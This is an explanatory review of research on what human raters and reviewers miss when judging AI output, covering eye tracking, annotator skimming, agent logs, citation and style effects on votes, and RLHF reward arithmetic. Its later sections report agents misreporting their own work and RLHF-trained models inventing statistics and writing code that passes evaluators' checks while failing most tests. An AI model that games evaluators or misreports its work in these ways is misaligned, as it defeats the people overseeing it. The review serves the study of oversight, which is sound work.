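Eye trackers can show whether people looked at a fault they did not report. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used 80 five-second videos without identifiable people, such as one of a lit match going into a glass of water. Half were real, and Google's Veo 3.1 generated a counterpart to each. Forty people first watched 20 videos and described each in a sentence. They then watched 20 others and judged whether each was AI-generated.

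Their judgements were right 66.4% of the time. Errors were about equally common on generated videos (18.1% of all answers) and real ones (15.5%), which gives a d′ of about 0.85, close to the 0.8 for the photographs of objects in Tan's experiment.

Participants' eyes moved similarly over real and generated videos. When they had to judge generated videos rather than just watch them, they fixated on each spot more briefly and moved their eyes further between spots. In one of these videos, a burning stick pops a balloon while part of the apparatus changes from one stick into two. People who were just watching looked mostly at the balloon, while those checking for AI looked more at the apparatus.

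In another generated video, an orange ball rolls quickly across the scene while a tennis ball gradually turns from green to brown. People who thought this video was real had looked more at other parts of the scene than people who recognised it as generated. Shi and colleagues conclude that they missed the fault because they were looking elsewhere, which would make these search errors. But someone who notices a ball changing colour will probably keep watching it, so noticing the fault could have caused the extra looking. Only about ten people judged each video, and the researchers describe the two videos as examples, without a statistical test.

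Across all the generated videos, people who wrongly judged one to be real made more fixations than people who recognised it as generated. They searched at least as much, but perhaps in the wrong places. The videos showed no recognisable people, so the rolling ball and the bursting balloon must have drawn attention for other reasons. A sudden event in a video can apparently distract viewers from a fault, much as a face might in a photograph.

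*Limits of Visual Saliency Models for AI-Generated Videos* (2026) used a task closer to a reviewer's. Its 13 participants watched 72 generated videos with various faults and rated each video's quality and how well it matched its prompt. They looked at very similar places. When the researchers used one viewer's gaze to predict where the others looked, the prediction scored 0.89, meaning it would rank a spot the others had looked at above a random spot 89% of the time. Computed saliency maps scored between 0.59 and 0.81.

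Reviewers who look at the same places will tend to miss the same faults. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of looking at a given fault. If they look independently, there is a 66% chance that at least one of them will look at it. If all three always look at the same places, the chance stays at 30%. Real viewers fall somewhere in between, and the score of 0.89 probably overstates how alike they are, because every trial began with a cross in the middle of the screen and everyone's gaze started there. High agreement also doesn't show whether the viewers looked at the faults.

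The kind of fault affects how much people look at it. In *Real or Synthetic?*, Klein, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had 36 people compare real and synthetic clips and try to pick out the synthetic ones. Participants did best when they could see the picture and worst when they had only the sound. They looked more at faults in how living things moved than at distorted textures. People have spent their lives watching others move, so they probably have a narrow sense of what normal movement looks like. However, a distorted texture can cover much of the frame and leave no single spot to look at, so viewers may have noticed it without looking at it for long.

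Familiarity may also help with animals in still pictures. In *AI Images vs. Real Photographs* (2025), 36 people saw 24 pictures for ten seconds each and were right about 70% of the time. Among the generated pictures, they recognised those of cats and dogs most often, at 81%. But there were only two generated pictures of each subject, so one badly made picture could account for the result.

### Eyes and jawlines in deepfakes

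In the most common kind of deepfake, software replaces the face of someone in a video with another person's face, so the manipulation is where people look most. Holmes, Somoray and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting fakes*, gave 32 people eye-tracking glasses and showed them ten short videos, half of them deepfakes. Participants could watch each video only once, and they were right 65% of the time.

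On average, participants made 10.6 fixations per video on the eyes, 5.8 on the mouth and 1.6 on the body. Some looked almost exclusively at the eyes and others almost exclusively at the mouth, but neither habit was related to accuracy. Their gaze was also much the same whether they judged a video correctly or not. With so few people and videos, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Still, participants looked repeatedly at the manipulated faces and often failed to recognise them as fake.

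Some of these apparent recognition errors may be search errors on a smaller scale. Holmes and colleagues suggest that the boundary of the face, and mismatches between the face and the body, are better clues than the eyes. Unless the face on the screen was very small, anyone looking at the eyes saw the jawline only in peripheral vision. An eye tracker can therefore record a look at "the face" even though the viewer never inspected the fault.

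The researchers did not track gaze at the boundary of the face or test whether looking there helps. Their closest evidence is that people who spent more of their time looking at the body tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.34), although this could be chance.

In a larger online experiment, Holmes and colleagues gave some of 391 people a list of detection tips before they judged 20 videos. One tip was to check whether the skin on the cheeks and forehead looked too smooth or too wrinkly. The tips changed what people said they had checked. Among those who received them, 16% mentioned skin in general, compared with 1% of the others, and 6% mentioned body movement, compared with 25%. Accuracy was 60% with the tips and 61% without them. People had apparently followed the advice, so either the tips pointed to the wrong places or people looked in the right places but couldn't recognise the faults.

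## Which parts of a chatbot's answer annotators read

To learn which parts of a chatbot's answer people skip, researchers have to record them reading. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded 300 people as they compared pairs of answers and chose the more helpful one. Their dataset, PreferRead, contains 1,000 pairs, and three people judged each pair.

In one pair of answers, someone had asked for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other mentioned mayonnaise and mustard, then added that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon. One annotator lingered over this odd claim and still chose the answer that contained it, so this can't have been a search error. But annotators also left parts of many answers unread, and they couldn't have noticed anything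 odd in those parts.

### Reading blurred text with a mouse

Eye trackers that can follow someone from word to word are expensive and require people to come to a laboratory. De Langis and colleagues wanted to record people working at home, so they blurred the prompt and the two answers below it, except for a small patch around the mouse cursor. Annotators had to move the cursor along a line to read it.

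The software recorded when the cursor entered and left each character. The researchers turned these records into reading times in four steps:

1. They added up the times for the characters in each word, which gave the length of each visit to that word.
2. They discarded visits shorter than 160 ms, when the cursor was probably just passing, and visits longer than 4,000 ms, when the person was probably distracted.
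3. They added up the remaining visits to get the total time for each word.
4. They calculated coverage, the share of words that a person had visited for at least 160 ms.

Psychologists had compared this method with eye tracking and found that both detect much the same reading habits, such as skipping words and going back to earlier ones. But they had tested only one or two sentences at a time, while a prompt and two answers in PreferRead averaged 356 words. Moving a mouse along every line is tiring, and some people in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down. Readers may have given up on an answer sooner than they would have with ordinary text.

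The length of the answers could have the opposite effect. They came from a public dataset published in 2022 and averaged fewer than 150 words, and the researchers left out the longest tenth of the items. Annotators probably skip more when they compare two answers of a thousand words each.

### The ends of answers

Annotators rarely skipped words near the beginning of an answer but skipped more towards the end. On average, they skipped 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, although the rejected answers were slightly shorter (130 words against 142).

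Average coverage was 55% for the answers and 59% for the prompts. Even a careful reader would not reach 100%, because people pass over words such as "a" and "the" in less than 160 ms and don't need to read the labels that show who is speaking. The researchers must have counted skipped words differently, since 45% of an average answer would be about 60 words. The two measures therefore can't be combined.

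De Langis and colleagues suggest that annotators often recognise the worse answer early and stop reading it. But stopping early could also be why they judge an answer to be worse. Someone who gives up halfway through, perhaps because using the mouse is tiresome, has seen fewer of the answer's merits. Nobody controlled how much each person read, so the data fit both explanations.

If annotators stop reading once they have seen enough to decide, they skip most where an error matters least, because a false statement at the end of an answer that has already lost doesn't change the result. Skipping matters more when the unread part contains something good, such as an important warning in the last sentence of an answer that began badly. It matters most when there are errors at the end of the winning answer. Annotators skipped less there, but still more than at the beginning.

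Some endings are also safe to skip. The answer about mayonnaise, for example, ends with a hope that it helped and an offer of more recipes. De Langis and colleagues did not report what the skipped passages contained, so it isn't clear how often annotators missed a fact or caveat rather than a pleasantry.

A reward model usually has no record of what annotators skipped. It learns from the full text of both answers, so a false closing sentence that nobody read still counts as part of the preferred answer.

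In 54% of trials, annotators went back to the prompt or one of the answers for at least a second. They went back to the answer they chose in 38.4% of cases, to the prompt in 26.1% and to the answer they rejected in 25.4%. Among those who re-read anything, 74% finished with the answer they chose, which the researchers interpret as a last check before submitting. This gives people another chance to notice an error in that answer. But someone who wants to confirm a choice may not be looking for errors, and at the speed these annotators read, a second is enough for only about three words.

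### Agreement between annotators

Average coverage was 58% among annotators who agreed with each other and 57% among those who disagreed, a difference well within chance. If skipping text led to worse judgements, those who disagreed might be expected to have read less. De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm annotation quality.

Two annotators can agree and both be wrong if they skip the same false sentence. Agreement can even rise as annotators notice fewer errors. Suppose answer A is better written than answer B but ends with a false claim. Annotators who notice the claim choose B and the rest choose A, so they all agree if nobody notices it.

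| Chance that an annotator notices the false claim | Chance that two annotators agree | Chance that most of three annotators choose B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | 78% |
| 40% | 52% | 35% |
| 10% | 82% | 3% |

A company that saw 82% agreement would probably be pleased with its annotators, even though they would almost always have picked the answer with the false claim.

PreferRead has no independent measure of which answer was better. The new annotators matched the preference recorded in the original dataset 59% of the time, but that preference was also one person's opinion. Agreement among them was also low (0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). With so much disagreement, a modest effect of skipping would be hard to detect.

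Average coverage also doesn't show which parts of an answer annotators skipped. Someone who skims the whole answer evenly can have the same coverage as someone who reads the first half closely and ignores the rest, but only the second reader is certain to miss an error in the last line.

Other habits did differ between the two groups. Annotators who agreed were more likely to re-read something. Those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the answers, and they read more slowly, at 338 ms per word compared with 315 ms. As with the doctored photographs, the slower judgements were probably the harder ones, since people hesitate and disagree more when two answers are about equally good.

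The researchers also compared which words annotators dwelt on. Annotators who agreed had 16% of these words in common, and those who disagreed had 13%. If people dwell on such different words, one of three annotators might catch an error the other two missed. But all three could still skip the end of an answer, even if they dwell on different words at the beginning.

### Eye tracking in the laboratory

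A laboratory eye tracker lets people read without having to uncover the text. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked 24 people as they judged pairs of answers to prompts from a set of 360. Participants saw and rated one answer at a time, then chose between the two.

The eye tracker recorded no fixation on 51% of the words in the answers, even though the conditions favoured careful reading. All the participants had at least a master's degree, they could skip some prompts they felt unqualified to judge, and the answers averaged only 58 words.

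Coverage of about half is therefore not in itself a sign of carelessness, because readers can recognise a short word while looking at the one beside it. The eye tracker is also imprecise, and the researchers had to assign each fixation to the nearest word and correct for drift between lines. A long run of unread words is better evidence of neglect than low overall coverage. De Langis and colleagues found more skipping near the ends of answers, but Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did not analyse where the unread words were.

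Participants spent slightly more time per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones. In PreferRead, people went back to the chosen answer more often. Both results can hold, because a reader can puzzle over each sentence of a poor answer and never return to it. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also took the labels "preferred" and "rejected" from the original dataset, not from their participants' own choices, so some participants may have preferred the answer labeled "rejected".

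### Layout and length

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary webcams to estimate where people looked. Its dataset, IFLLM, contains 1,336 tasks from 59 crowd workers. In each task, a worker picked a topic, asked at least three questions about it and rated the answers. Some tasks showed one answer at a time and others two side by side. The researchers chose topics that people had probably heard of but didn't know well.

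On average, workers paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. In the right-hand answer they concentrated on the opening words, but in the left-hand answer they looked more at the end of the first line and the beginning of the next few. De Langis and colleagues consider webcams too imprecise to follow the small eye movements of reading, so these exact positions are less reliable than the general preference for the top.

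Workers finished short answers quickly and then reread them, but they moved through longer answers more slowly and spent more of their time on the early part. They did not necessarily lose interest, since a longer answer takes more time to read and a reader will have covered a smaller share of it at any given point in the session.

Workers also varied widely around these averages. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and returned to earlier text, and some barely read the answer. The last group could miss an error anywhere, so moving the important information to the top would not help them much.

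The webcam study also found that mouse and gaze positions moved together on longer answers, where people had to scroll, but were only weakly related on short ones, which people can read without touching the mouse. PreferRead avoided this problem by requiring people to use the mouse to reveal the text. A company that records ordinary mouse movements could easily assume from a still mouse that an answer wasn't read.

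Chang and colleagues trained a program to predict which of two answers a worker would prefer. Programs that used only the text were right about 55% of the time, while one that also used mouse and gaze records was right 64% of the time. The further someone had read into an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it. This fits the PreferRead data, in which people skipped fewer words in the answers they chose.

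The researchers think the text alone was a poor guide because the answers rarely contained mistakes obvious to someone unfamiliar with the topic. Such a person could read every word and still make a recognition error.

None of these three teams planted errors in the answers, so their records show which words people skipped but not which errors they missed as a result.

### Bugs in later files

Studies of code review come closer to a direct test, because a bug has a definite place in the code. Programmers usually review each other's changes before adding them to a shared program, and websites such as GitHub list the changed files in alphabetical order. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 106 people reviewed code with bugs in known files. Reviewers were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last, and spent less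 time on the later files.

This is the best evidence that people miss more errors in material that comes late. The same may not be true within a single answer, because a reviewer has to open or scroll to each file, while a chatbot's 140-word answer fits on one screen.

Rahman and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 330,343 real pull requests. They found that 56.7% of files in the first position were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of files in the thirtieth. The difference is small and may have little to do with attention. Only large pull requests have a thirtieth file, alphabetical order groups files by folder, and the later bug may not have been in the code that people reviewed.

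Each file was also less likely to receive a comment in a larger pull request. Each additional file reduced the odds by about 8.7%, so ten more files would reduce them by about 60%. But files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Reviewers may comment most on complicated files, which have more bugs to begin with, and many comments concern matters other than bugs.

### Code with an AI label

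Reviewers might read more carefully if they know that an AI wrote the text. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 software practitioners who reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as AI-generated. Each section carried the label for some participants and not for others.

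Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, for the most demanding section, which had 25 lines, but the distance their eyes jumped between fixations did not change. Longer jumps suggest that a reader is skipping over code, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that the label made people slower but no more thorough. Several participants believed they had been more thorough.

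The length of these jumps is only a rough measure of care. Someone who reads the same lines twice makes jumps of the same length both times, even though the second reading may reveal a bug. The researchers planted faults in the files but deliberately did not record how many people found them. That record could have shown how well jump length reflects care.

### Planted errors in an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, counted the errors people missed. They asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code on its own. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed a set of automatic checks but broke one of the requirements in the written brief. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

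In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the example in the brief might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. A participant could also find the defect by reading the code.

The researchers had usable results for 71 silent defects:

| What happened | Number of defects |
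|---|---|
| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant did not realise it | 5 |
| The participant never produced evidence that exposed the defect | 34 |

Most of the 43 failures therefore happened because people did not check the right thing. In 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond the required automatic checks, but many only reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work. In 79% of the failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

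The 34 cases in the last row resemble search errors, but some may have been recognition errors, since a person who sees nothing wrong with a line has no reason to test it. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses, but the researchers reported only general measures, such as fixations per minute, and not whether people had looked at the faulty line. Those measures did not reliably distinguish the defects people fixed from those they missed.

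Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many defects people fixed. Success rates for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

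Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% versus 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Both differences are hard to interpret, because someone who finds a defect then needs time to understand and repair it.

Halfway through the experiment, participants learned how well their solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of defects, up from 28%, although they were no more likely to do extra checks. Learning that code could pass and still be wrong may have helped them target their checks better, but they had also had more practice by then.

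### What people check in an agent's log

Agents also do tasks that leave no code to inspect, such as comparing prices or ordering food on websites. They usually keep a log of their actions with explanations and screenshots. These logs can be very long, and people seldom read them all the way through. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which seventeen software developers described spot-checking agents' work instead of reviewing it in full.

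*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of people using such logs, with twelve participants each. The errors were the agent's own. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the twelve attempts, it could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer.

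In the third study, participants judged whether an agent's finished work was correct. They often checked the parts that were easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text beside it, and missed errors elsewhere. Checking a sum, for example, doesn't reveal that one of the prices in it is a guess. In PreferRead, by contrast, the unread words were mostly near the end. Whether people check part of a log may depend more on how much work it takes than on where that part appears.

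The researchers also compared the ordinary log with a new display that listed the task's requirements, marked which ones the agent had met and linked each to the evidence. Participants were right 73% of the time with the ordinary log and 77% with the new display, a difference of two judgements out of 48. Judging by the reported averages, they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with each. Their average confidence in the wrong results they accepted was 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary log and 4.8 with the new display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside the requirements contributed to this, since the display also showed one when the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement.

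A person who reads the relevant line of a log can still miss an error if that line is false. In the first study, one participant asked the agent to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The participant read and believed the log, which listed three items in the basket, but the basket on the restaurant's website contained only two.

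## Confident wrong answers and training on human approval

Even a rater who reads every word of an answer may accept a false statement because it sounds confident. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this by having AI models answer requests in different tones. When asked how to make sloe gin, a model told to sound authoritative gave a brisk recipe. The same model, told to sound uncertain, explained how to make ordinary gin instead and wrongly stated that distilling it removes the alcohol. Hesitant answers can also be wrong, so raters have to check the facts whatever the tone.

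### Authoritative and hesitant answers

Five models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. They worked either normally or under one of four hidden instructions: to sound uncertain, to sound authoritative, to use simple language or to use complex language. Annotators saw each request with two answers and marked whether each answer contained any of seven kinds of error. The researchers told them to check for factual errors using Google or Wikipedia. Annotators earned £0.60 per pair, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical annotator probably spent less than three minutes on each pair.

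To estimate the true error rates, Hosking and colleagues carefully checked 300 answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Annotators | Careful check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

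Annotators reported too few errors in every row, especially for authoritative answers. They marked factual errors in these at about an eleventh of the rate that the careful check found, compared with a fifth for ordinary answers and more than half for hesitant ones. As a result, annotators were three times as likely to mark a factual error in a hesitant answer as in an authoritative one, although the careful check found that hesitant answers were half as likely to contain one.

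Annotators may have reported more errors in hesitant answers because they were more suspicious of them and raised more false alarms, not because they found more of the real errors. Another result supports this. Annotators also reported more factual errors in an answer when the researchers showed it with the wrong request, although its facts were no less true. A bad overall impression apparently made them think the facts were wrong too.

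The comparison has other weaknesses. The careful check covered only about 60 answers in each row, so 24.6% is roughly 14 answers. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. They also combined several annotators' marks by majority, which would usually have excluded an error that only one person in four noticed. The hidden instructions also changed what the answers claimed as well as their tone, since hesitant answers tended to be shorter and contain fewer factual claims. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers would have to present the same false claim in both styles.

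Complex language did not hide errors in the same way. Annotators reported factual errors about equally often in simple and complex answers, and the careful check found fewer in the complex ones.

The marks don't show why annotators missed so much. They may have looked up fewer claims when an answer sounded confident, much as a viewer may never look at a racket. Or they may have doubted a claim but then trusted the confident wording, which would be a decision error.

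Factual errors also had little effect on how good people thought an answer was. In an earlier part of the study, a separate group rated answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Other people had marked the errors, so the raters may have missed them, or noticed them and cared more about something else. More assertive answers also received higher scores, with a correlation of 0.68, though being good may make an answer sound more assertive.

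### Citations that do not support the claim

Many chatbots can now search the web and cite what they find. Readers can see at a glance that an answer has citations, but they must open the cited pages to check whether they support its claims. The number of citations is therefore a surface feature, like length or layout.

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected votes on a website where people asked their own questions, compared answers from two anonymous models and chose the better one. They then used a language model to match each claim in about 800 of the conversations with its citation and classify the cited page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.

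The researchers added the number of citations of each kind to the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that reward models usually use. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. An answer one unit ahead in either kind, on the researchers' scale, would win about 57% of the votes against an otherwise equal answer. Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

The similar weights suggest that few people checked the citations, but they don't prove that irrelevant citations won votes. Some pages counted as irrelevant were about a closely related topic, and an answer that cites many of them may also cover more of the subject. The language model will also have misjudged some citations.

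Researchers seem harder to impress when they vote on answers in their own field. *SciArena* (2025) describes a similar website for questions about the scientific literature, and reports that its users clearly preferred relevant citations that supported the claims. Length also affected their votes less, with a weight of 0.14 compared with 0.33 in Search Arena.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 of these comparisons, made by 102 researchers, in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. An answer's chance of winning was 3.5 percentage points lower for each standard deviation by which it led its rival in number of citations, and 1.8 points higher for a similar lead in variety of sources. In a smaller dataset, annotators who had or were studying for a PhD also preferred fewer citations and more varied sources. They also penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match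 the reference list, which a reader can check without opening any of the sources.

Both groups had access to the sources, but Search Arena's users could presumably follow links as well. Knowing the subject may matter more, since a researcher may recognise that a familiar paper doesn't support a claim. However, the two analyses are not directly comparable, because Hou and colleagues allowed for the variety of sources and for differences in content, which could change the apparent effect of the number of citations.

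Replacing human raters with language models doesn't remove the preference for answers with more varied citations. Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to four models that could not open the sources. All four showed this preference, roughly three to four times as strongly as the researchers who had rated the answers.

### Rankings corrected for style

Votes of this kind also produce public rankings of chatbots. To find out how much style contributes, statisticians can estimate its effect on the votes and remove it from the ranking. For a single feature such as length, the formula is:

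P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a − w × d))

Here a and b are the two models' scores, d is how much longer A's answer is, and w is the weight that best fits the votes. With several features, each has its own weight and difference.

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied this correction to one of the best-known rankings. They adjusted for length, headings, bold text and lists, and found that length mattered most. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

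The correction can still change a ranking a lot. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied Compar:IA, a ranking run by the French government. On 27 July 2026, switching on the website's own correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first. The researchers also applied a fuller correction to about 127,000 votes, allowing for formatting, length, readability and vocabulary, and it moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

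The effect on a single vote was much smaller. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, so an answer that would otherwise have won half the votes would win about 53%. Small advantages like this add up in a ranking because some models use far more formatting than others.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared the original and corrected rankings with seven benchmarks that involve no votes. Correcting for style did not improve the agreement, though it should have if style had been concealing how capable the models were. With the broadest benchmark, the correlation was 0.72 for the original ranking, 0.70 after correcting for formatting and 0.64 after the fuller correction. Correcting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven, though none of these differences was statistically clear. Good models may also write well-organised answers,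 in which case the correction removes part of what makes them good.

Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one question, but only 3.1% higher odds when they had asked at least two. People who have read more of a model's output may rely less on its layout. But users choose whether to continue, so those who do may differ in other ways.

The rankings show that style correlates with votes, but not that it hides errors, because nobody checked the answers for mistakes. Hosking's experiment is better evidence on whether style hides errors, since it included a fact check.

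### What a rarely noticed fault does to the reward

As the racket example showed, the penalty for a fault in training depends on how many raters notice it. Suppose a share q of raters notice the fault and the rest guess. The clean output then wins this share of the comparisons:

q + (1 − q) / 2 = (1 + q) / 2

In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between the two rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning:

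reward gap = ln((1 + q) / (1 − q))

The values of q in the table are illustrative. The last column shows roughly how many comparisons are needed for the clean output's lead to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real preference from guessing.

| Raters who notice the fault (q) | Clean output wins | Reward gap | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 2.20 | 6 |
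| 50% | 75% | 1.10 | 16 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.20 | 400 |

A fault that 10% of raters notice gets about a tenth of the penalty of one that 80% notice. The reward model also needs many more comparisons to learn it, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the share of raters who notice the fault. Real data would require even more, because the two outputs in each comparison also differ in many other ways.

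Training on human approval can reward an answer with a rarely noticed error if the answer also has a quality raters like. Suppose the wrong answer sounds more confident, and raters who don't notice the error choose it 60% of the time. If 10% of raters notice the error and choose the correct answer, the correct answer wins only 46% of the comparisons (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), and the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher. The correct answer wins most comparisons only if more than one rater in six notices the error. Hosking's results suggest that a confident tone could also reduce the share of raters who notice.

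However, training may still remove a fault that lowers the reward only slightly. How strongly the model responds to the reward depends on β, the strength of the usual penalty for changing the model too much. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of producing the faulty output rather than the clean one by exp(−gap / β), where the gap is the difference in reward between the two.

Suppose half of the outputs have the fault before training. If β is 1, a reward gap of 2.20 reduces that share to 10%, while a gap of 0.20 reduces it only to 45%. But if β is 0.1, the gap of 0.20 reduces it to about 12%. Enough training could therefore remove a neglected fault, provided that the reward model has learned to detect it and no attractive feature accompanies it. If a confident tone accompanies the fault and earns more reward than the fault loses, more training would make the fault more common.

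### Training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training a model on human approval affects people's ability to judge it. They used two tasks whose answers they could check independently.

In the reading task, Llama 2, a small language model from Meta, had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it in two separate runs, one with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other with a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

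In the programming task, another small model wrote Python programs. Because there were too few human ratings of such programs to train a reward model, the researchers imitated how people check them. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests from a much longer list.

Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 student programmers then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. The outputs came from 250 questions in the reading task and 250 problems in the programming task.

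| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward specific to the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the outputs, but people approved of them more often, by 6.0 percentage points in the first row, 9.4 in the second and 14.3 in the third. In the reading task, people's error rate after the model was trained with the task-specific reward was above the 50% they would get by tossing a coin.

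They were no less careful with the trained model's output. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

But people had only three minutes to check a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. At an ordinary reading speed, they could have read about a fifth of it. Many of their mistakes may therefore have been search errors, in which they never reached the sentence that showed the answer was wrong. The trained model's arguments also contained quotations, some invented and some taken selectively from the passage. In one case about open-access journals, the model invented economic figures to support the wrong answer, and an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

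The programs show more directly how errors can survive in the parts people don't check. For one problem, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The program written after training passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed all of the evaluator's tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests.

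As a check, Wen and colleagues trained the models on whether their outputs were correct. The outputs improved, and the wrong ones misled people far less often than they did after training on the imperfect rewards.

### Problems with the reading task

The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* argues that flaws in the experiment may explain much of this result. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that it cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens during training. Using GPT-4o, they estimated that only 12 to 14% of the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right.

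The critics repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

This is strong evidence that the original conditions were unusually bad, but the critics did not repeat the evaluation with people, so the remaining 28% of wrong answers may still have become more convincing. Their follow-up test also leaves the cause partly unclear. They brought back the shortened passages and the reward model without access to the passages, but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, so using a newer model or step-by-step reasoning may have prevented part of the original problem.

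A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that many companies with less computing power than the leading ones also have to shorten long texts. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long document.

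That situation is partly realistic, since annotators skip parts of even short answers. But a human rater with three minutes can still check some of the passage. This reward model could check none of it, so it had almost no way of detecting a wrong answer, and q was close to zero. A persuasive argument could still earn a reward. Wen's reading task therefore shows what can happen when ratings contain almost no information about accuracy, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

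The programming result is harder to dismiss. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The critics didn't retrain that model, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect. They also accept the general point that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

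Two other results point in the same direction, though neither measures missed errors. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, which it gives as a 48% increase. In a test called Marketplace, the trained model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and true but misleading statements. These results don't show that the raters failed to notice the misleading statements.

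The other result comes from Hosking and colleagues, who compared models from Cohere with a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained with RLHF. When people rated the answers as equally good, they rated those from Llama 2 as more assertive. The models' training also differed in other ways, so RLHF may not be the reason.

### The same question for images and video

These training experiments used only text, so they can't show whether preference training leaves some faults in pictures uncorrected. Based on the reward calculation, preference training should reduce extra fingers faster than impossible shadows, because more raters notice the fingers. If 28% of raters noticed a wrong shadow, as in the lamppost experiment, the reward gap would be 0.58. Raters who compare whole pictures without a hint would presumably notice fewer wrong shadows, so the gap would be smaller.

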